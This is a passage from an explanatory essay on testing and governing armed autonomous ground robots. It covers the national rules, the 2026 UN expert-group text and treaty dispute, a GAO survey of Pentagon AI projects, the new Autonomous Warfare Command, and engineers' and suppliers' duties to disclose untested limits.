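| Twelve months without a retest | All results from tests with operators |

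When test evidence expires, the robot should lose only the functions that depend on it. The robot could still patrol and send pictures while testers repeat the trials. A senior commander may need to permit an attack function before the trials are finished, but should do so by name and for a fixed number of days, and should tell the operators which results they can no longer rely on.

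## Which of these requirements do governments impose, and what do developers owe beyond them?

Most of the rules for the armed ground robot apply to the customer rather than the company that builds it, because governments wrote them for ministries, reviewers and commanders. They affect the company's engineers mainly through the contract, which may require a great deal of evidence or very little.

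### The rules in force

The oldest of these rules is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977. A state that has joined the protocol and is studying, developing, acquiring or adopting a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article doesn't prescribe a method, and states don't have to publish the result. To judge whether soldiers could lawfully use the ground robot in a street, a lawyer needs to know how often it mistakes tripods for rifles, but the article doesn't require the lawyer to check the manufacturer's figure. The United States and Türkiye haven't joined the protocol, although the Pentagon reviews its weapons under its own policy.

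The American directive requires testing and training, and some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this approval when the military need is urgent, but can't waive the legal review. After a waiver, the officials who would have asked for evidence about the interface and the training no longer have to. The Pentagon had 90 days to update the directive, and that period ended in September, so a company should check which version its contract refers to.

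In Britain, the Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), sets out how staff should apply five principles: human centricity, responsibility, understanding, mitigation of bias and harm, and reliability. It also requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers for the responsible use of AI. The European Union restricts what it funds through the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research. The fund's 2021 regulation excludes lethal autonomous weapons that leave no possibility of meaningful human control over selection and engagement decisions in strikes against humans. The fund can still pay for early-warning systems and defensive countermeasures, and the exclusion doesn't bind companies that don't seek its money.

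| Rule | Who must follow it | What it asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | States that have joined the protocol | A legal review of each new weapon | What evidence the reviewer needs |
| American directive | The Department of Defense | Testing, training and, for some weapons, senior approval | How many operators must succeed |
| JSP 936 | The British Ministry of Defence | Five principles and named senior officers | How reliable is reliable enough |
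| European Defence Fund | Applicants for its money | The possibility of meaningful human control in strikes on people | What makes control meaningful |

None of these rules sets a number of trials or a share of operators who must stop the robot's mistakes, but a buyer can put both in the contract. UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, announced a briefing in March 2026 by SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, on how states buy military AI. The announcement described procurement as the phase in which states specify how people and machines will interact, conduct legal reviews and carry out assurance. A contract could, for example, require that 95% of corporals each stop at least 90% of the robot's wrong proposals. Without such a term, the company can deliver a robot that no corporal has ever supervised.

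### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The United Nations expert group adopted "elements of an instrument" for lethal autonomous weapons by consensus in September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The elements aren't binding, as Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports, but they are the closest thing to an agreed international standard.

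The definition matters to engineers because it depends on what a weapon can do. In a United Nations transcript of the final day, the chair explained that a weapon's design purpose and primary function don't determine whether it meets the definition. Suppose the ground robot normally waits for an operator's approval, but has a setting that lets it select and attack targets without one. On the chair's reading, it apparently counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system even if its unit never uses the setting. To keep it outside the definition, the makers would have to remove the capability, not just switch it off. The chair also distinguished between attacking a particular formation that people have identified and selecting targets from within a class, and said that a weapon that selects its own targets this way still meets the definition. The American directive makes the same distinction.

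The group's earlier drafts contained much of what testers need. The December 2025 version of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) would have had states make sure that people understand a weapon's capabilities, limits and likely effects, through testing and evaluation, including realistic simulations, and by training commanders and operators. The draft also included provisions for understandable interfaces, measures against automation bias, and a new review after any change that significantly affects how the weapon selects and engages targets. But nearly all of these provisions used "should" rather than the stronger "must".

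The July 2026 draft was more demanding. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it called for testing in realistic and variable operational environments, and for the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable. The ICRC considered these provisions essential to meaningful human control.

Several of them didn't survive the last week. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what the group cut and names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes:

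| Subject | Earlier drafts | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Required of the weapon's operation | Removed |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account in both | References removed |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | Reference removed |
| Applicable law | International law, in particular the law of war | Only the law of war |

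The phrase for the human role also seems to have changed. At the end, the chair and Türkiye both referred to "control and human judgment", without "context-appropriate". With the words in this order, a reader could argue that only the judgment has to be human. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement from the final week, had strongly recommended attaching "human" to both "judgment" and "control".

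What remains could still be useful. Presenting the result in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair described measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life, based on a requirement that people can understand its use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. A state that takes this requirement seriously still has to measure predictability and reliability, because people can't understand a robot's effects without knowing its error rate. But because the text no longer names those four properties, a less serious state doesn't have to address them explicitly. Leaving out the design stage is also a loss, because that is when the makers decide how long the robot waits before firing and what its operator can see.

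The revised draft of 3 September also omitted the December draft's provision against states making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully, except for the few they need for training and countermeasures. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Chile, Cuba and New Zealand objected to the omission or regretted it. The provision would have applied from manufacture onward, whereas a rule on use applies only once soldiers have the weapon.

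Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations and doesn't require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also didn't want anyone to read the text as requiring states to share source code or training data. It is reasonable to protect these from a rival state, but that would be a bad reason to keep them from the army's own testers, who may need the training data to guess which situations the robot's training didn't cover.

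### The dispute over a treaty

Anews reports that in November 2026 the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the experts met, gave the group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal force, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

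Supporters of binding rules are in the majority. By September, 76 states had called for negotiations, and 70 of them were among the convention's 128 parties, or about 55%. In November, around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The ICRC noted that 163 states had backed a call to negotiate in a General Assembly committee a month earlier. Voting for a resolution commits a state to less than supporting a particular treaty does, so the figures aren't directly comparable. A majority can't force a decision, because the convention works by consensus and any party can block one.

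Russia argued in September that the law of war already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and said it saw no convincing reason to add restrictions in advance. It also thinks such weapons can reduce harm and that each state should choose its own forms and methods of human control. ThePrint reported in March that the United States also opposes new binding instruments because it considers existing law sufficient. In 2025, the United States objected to the term "context-appropriate human judgment and control" because it is new, states interpret it differently, and the law of war doesn't require it. According to Reaching Critical Will, the United States wanted the group to set out the existing legal requirements in detail, along with specific measures that help carry them out.

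Austria answered that states need legal clarity, because many different national approaches and interpretations could undermine the law. It also warned that another round of discussion without a clear aim wouldn't resolve the issues the group had failed to resolve. Others want a treaty because they think existing law leaves gaps in accountability, since it places obligations on states and people and not on machines.

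The American objection to the vague term is sound, but the group also removed "predictable" and "reliable", which are much closer to something a tester can measure. Removing those two words does not seem to make the text more specific.

Those who say existing law suffices are right about what soldiers may do. An attack on a surveyor is no more lawful because a robot proposed it. But the law of war mostly covers attacks, and has few rules on how much evidence an army needs before it relies on a machine. Two armies could buy the same robot, one after testing it with 59 operators and the other after watching a demonstration, and both could sincerely claim to have followed the law. A treaty could set a minimum for that evidence. The September text doesn't, so its supporters would still have to get a minimum agreed in the next two years.

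The ICRC wants two further rules that would make testing easier. The first would prohibit autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons wouldn't pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers, and it fears that police forces and criminals would use them. The second rule would restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A bus, by contrast, may be a lawful target while it carries troops and a civilian object an hour later. Testers can measure how well a robot recognises a tank, but no set of pictures would let them measure how well it identifies what a bus is being used for, because the pictures don't show that.

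These rules have a military disadvantage. An army couldn't let a robot independently attack a lorry full of ammunition, even if everyone was sure what the lorry carried. But a person could still select the lorry, and the robot could then help to hit it.

### How far do developers follow the rules?

In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the American government for Congress, published a survey of officials who work on ten Pentagon AI projects. The projects include software that identifies targets, processes surveillance data or supports tactical decisions. The Pentagon is building more than 300 such projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* gives the main results:

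- six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment;
- four said the project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's "responsible AI" tenets;
- three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after fielding.

The six tenets come from a 2021 memo that stresses oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, called the document "a memo, right, at the end of the day". The tenets aren't rules, so an official whose project departs from them may not have broken any.

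The survey shows that some teams write requirements without the Pentagon's guidance, which has to appear there if anyone is going to test for it. It doesn't establish that the Pentagon generally ignores its own guidance, because ten projects are too few to describe all 300. Even if they were a random sample, four out of ten would be compatible with anything from about 12% to 74% of all projects (a 95% confidence interval). The officials were also reporting on their own work. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage, when requirements can still change.

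It is worrying that the three officials were unsure about monitoring, because a team has to design the system to record proposals and refusals. If the team leaves the question until after delivery, the data may not exist.

Officials told the GAO that better access to people who know the guidelines would help them. In 2023, the division that helps teach the guidelines had permission to hire ten people. By February 2026 it had hired three, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the other posts. The Pentagon agreed with the GAO's recommendations to clarify responsibilities and deal with the shortage. KJZZ reports that it hadn't carried them out by 22 October, but the GAO's report had appeared only eight days earlier.

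### The Pentagon's case for speed

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objected to the time these steps take, citing staffing and committee cycles "measured in months and years". He called military AI a race in which the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

His plans for a new headquarters follow from this. On 30 September, he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and other robots across the armed forces. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a one-page memo that sets these dates:

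| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Tell the armed services to set up career fields for robotics | 4 December 2026 |
| Confer with Congress about powers to buy equipment | 31 December 2026 |
| Nominate a commander | 7 January 2027 |
| Reach initial operational capability | 1 October 2027 |

The memo describes the command's mission as building cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers, and "winning the cost exchange". If an enemy can destroy a tank with a drone that costs a tiny fraction as much, an army that takes years to approve its own drones will lose equipment and soldiers it could have saved.

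This argument deserves to be taken seriously, because slow testing can also kill people. But it compares the risk of waiting with the risk of a fault in the robot, and only testing can measure the second. Suppose the ground robot would save two soldiers' lives a month and trials would take three months, so that six soldiers would die because of the wait. Correcting a fault found in the trials would save twelve civilians over a year if the fault would have killed one a month, but only three if it would have killed one every four months. Before the trials, nobody knows which is the case. Adding up the deaths also assumes that an army may weigh its soldiers' lives equally against civilians' lives, which many people would reject.

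However, an army can usually field some of a robot's functions while it tests the others. In the first month, it could send the robot out unarmed to patrol and carry supplies while testers examine the attack function. This would save some of the six lives without exposing anyone to the fault. Hegseth also complains mainly about staff and committees, which an army can cut without shortening the trials.

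A single command might even improve supervision. With a career field for robotics, operators could stay in the job long enough to become good at it, which Patriot crews often didn't. One headquarters could also collect reports of near misses from every service. But none of the milestones that Vincent reports concerns testing or operator qualification, and a deadline for initial capability creates pressure to rush both.

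The new command needs authorisation from Congress. If Congress doesn't pass legislation, the defense secretary can delegate the powers he already has, according to the memo.

### What engineers owe when the rules run out

In *Building a Better WarBot* (2009), Robert Sparrow argues that designers of uncrewed military systems have to consider ethical requirements as well as operational ones, because these systems help to determine who lives and dies. He groups the issues under two headings, building safe systems and designing for the law of armed conflict.

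For most of a specification, it is fair for the army to decide what it needs and for the supplier to deliver it. But the army can't ask for protection against a danger it doesn't know about. If an engineer has seen the software outline crutches as rifles, and the contract covers only tripods, nobody else is in a position to act. The engineer knows enough to be held responsible, and staying silent would be a choice to leave people carrying crutches at risk.

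Engineers' first duty is therefore to tell the buyer what mistakes they have seen the robot make, how often and in what conditions each occurred, and which conditions nobody has tested. This information also has to reach the operators. The Army's findings about the Patriot's mistakes did not reach its operators, and the same would happen with a 400-page annex that only the procurement office reads.

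Companies have two reasons to resist sharing the list. First, a rival may use it to win the next contract, but a buyer can deal with this by requiring the same list from every bidder. Second, an enemy who obtained the list would learn how to fool the robot. This is a good reason to keep it from the public, but not from the soldiers who depend on the robot. If the details are too sensitive to share with every soldier, instructors can still train operators to recognise the robot's mistakes without explaining their causes.

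Engineers should also refuse to certify what nobody has tested. Suppose the ground robot has passed 299 trials on dry roads, and a manager wants a certificate by Friday that it is safe for patrols in all weather. The engineer can certify only the dry-road results. Even if people in the industry know not to take a broader certificate literally, a lieutenant who doesn't know this may rely on it and send the robot out in the rain.

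This refusal doesn't stop the army from using the robot. A senior commander can read "not tested in rain", decide that the need is urgent enough, and explicitly accept that risk. The certificate only ensures that the commander knows about the risk. The duty therefore holds even when an official has lawfully waived the tests, because permission to proceed without evidence doesn't show how the robot would perform.

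A general duty to refuse the work altogether is harder to justify. Refusal is clearly right if a customer wants the ground robot to fire on anyone in a residential street, since no disclosure or honest certificate would make it acceptable to build. Most cases are less clear. The usual objection to refusing is that another engineer will do the job, perhaps less carefully, so leaving makes the robot worse and saves nobody. This is sometimes true, and an engineer who can still get the twelve-second window lengthened has a good reason to stay. But the same reasoning would excuse almost anyone for almost anything, and engineers who want to keep their salary have a motive to accept it. They can test it by asking what their staying has changed. An engineer who has raised the same fault for a year, and has seen the company ship it in three versions, can't easily claim to be a moderating influence.

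A single engineer who objects is also easy to replace. The duty is more realistic if the company gives its test staff a way to report problems directly to the buyer and the contract forbids the company from punishing them for doing so.

### When the supplier sets the limits

Companies can refuse, as individuals can. Early in 2026, the Pentagon demanded that the American company Anthropic make its Claude language models available for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models weren't reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a risk to its supply chain, and Anthropic went to court.

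The reply to Anthropic is that elected governments, rather than firms, should set the limits on military force, because voters can remove a government but not a company's directors. If every supplier could impose its own conditions, the rules for a war would depend on who made the software, and an army might discover in the middle of an operation that a supplier considers the operation wrong. People who welcome the restriction on autonomous weapons might object if another supplier's conditions made a weapon less restrained.

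This seems right about political questions, and the exception for surveillance is largely political. Legislatures and courts should decide how much the state may watch its citizens, even if a company may decline to help. The exception for weapons is different to the extent that it rests on reliability. A manufacturer that tells an air force not to run an engine above a certain temperature is disclosing a limit that it usually knows better than the buyer does, and this doesn't usurp anybody's authority.

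The Pentagon could answer that it knows the missions, has its own test ranges, and would test any weapon before using it. If it runs those tests, the results should count for more than the supplier's general opinion of its models. A permanent ban by the supplier would then be hard to defend on grounds of reliability, because it would stay in place after the evidence had changed. A better condition would name the function, the missing evidence, and the test that would supply it. The supplier could still refuse on moral grounds, but it should then state those grounds instead of giving a technical reason.

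A buyer that penalises a supplier for stating a limit also harms itself, because the next company that finds a fault in its targeting software may describe it more vaguely. Governments can always choose another supplier. Treating the refusal as a security threat goes further, and it discourages suppliers from being honest about what they haven't tested.

The argument for deferring to elected governments is strongest where a legislature has made a decision. "All lawful purposes" includes anything the law doesn't address, and the law doesn't yet set how many operators must be able to stop a robot's mistakes or how often the robot may make them. Until it does, a company that builds only to the legal minimum leaves these numbers to an official who may have the power to waive the review.
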